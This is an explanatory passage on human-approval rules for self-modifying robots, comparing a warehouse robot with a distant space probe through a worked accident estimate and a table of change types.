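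People make mistakes even when they are paying attention, as the Truss Link operator and the X-15's ground controllers did. Eiben and colleagues add that people may grow fond of robots, particularly ones with big eyes or appealing movements, and that this could make controllers less objective or reluctant to switch a robot off. They also consider whether people might see evolving robots as a form of life and feel that a kill switch is wrong. That seems unlikely with ordinary repair robots, but attachment to a familiar machine could well affect a decision to scrap it.

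Human approval is most useful when the person has information the robot lacks, enough time to consider it and a real option to refuse. For example, an operator may know that a school group is visiting the warehouse, which the robot's sensors would not detect.

### Three approval rules

A robot's owner could require approval for every change, require it only for changes outside a pre-checked set, or let the robot act and report afterwards. The comparison below, which is not an adopted standard, is based on whether the robot can reverse each change, whether the change creates new hazards and where any new parts come from.

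#### A warehouse robot beside people

Having a human approve every change is sensible for a single experimental robot. In a large warehouse, operators would get so many requests that they would tend to rush their reviews. Letting robots make repairs from a pre-checked set without individual approval would leave operators more time for unusual cases.

In the example above, suppose that 900 of the thousand changes belong to the set and only one of these is dangerous. Operators then spend five hours reviewing the other hundred and catch eight in ten of the nine dangerous ones, so about 1.8 get through on average. With the one dangerous change in the set and 0.3 accidents from waiting, the total is about three accidents, compared with five under careful review of everything.

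That advantage depends on how well engineers chose the set. If it contained five of the ten dangerous changes, the total would be about six, which is worse than reviewing everything carefully. The set should therefore exclude changes whose effects engineers can't predict, even if these are common.

In the warehouse, a robot should act before getting approval only when the action immediately makes people safer, such as slowing down or lowering a load. A stationary robot can usually wait for a technician, so getting it back to work is not urgent enough to justify an unchecked change.

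#### A probe beyond quick contact

No one is close enough to the probe to be injured by it or to rescue it. If a human had to approve every change, the mission could be lost while a request was still on its way to Earth. The probe therefore needs to act first when a fault is urgent, as with the short circuit. But if a jammed module were drawing only 5 watts, the same battery would last 20 hours, leaving ample time to ask before discarding the module.

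If the probe can safely wait for a reply, it should therefore ask a human before making any change outside the pre-checked set. If it can't wait that long, it should choose the most easily reversed action that keeps it working, then report what it did and why.

#### Applying the criteria

| Change | Can the robot reverse it? | New hazards | Source of parts | Warehouse robot | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
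| Switch to a slower, tested gait | Yes | Few, if the stop still works | No new parts | Make the change and log it | Make the change and report it |
| Fit an identical spare with a full record | Usually | Few, if it passes its checks | Known | Make the change and log it | Make the change and report it |
| Build a longer arm from its own modules | Usually | Greater reach and lower load limit | Known | Ask first | Ask unless the fault is urgent |
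| Fit a part found nearby | Not always, if the part damages the robot | Hard to predict | Unknown | Ask, after a technician inspects it | Use only if nothing else will work, after isolation and testing |
| Discard a module permanently | No | A loose part, and fewer spares | No new parts | Ask first | Ask unless the fault is urgent |

Retracing moves did little to restore the simulated spacecraft to their original shapes, so reversibility needs a practical test. A robot should count a change as reversible only if it still has the power, parts and free space to undo it. Physical effects outside the robot may be harder to reverse than the change itself. The Singapore document makes whoever controls an agent's environment responsible for stopping the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects. In a warehouse, that could mean recovering a dropped load or returning a part to its owner.

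All three rules also need someone who can answer for the result. Eiben and colleagues draw on an account of human control in which at least one person must understand how the system works and why its behaviour matters morally. With individual approval, that person could be the operator, if they have time to understand the request. When a robot acts from a pre-checked set or reports afterwards, it should be the person who authorised the rule, who should also review the reports and remove a change from the set if it starts causing problems.
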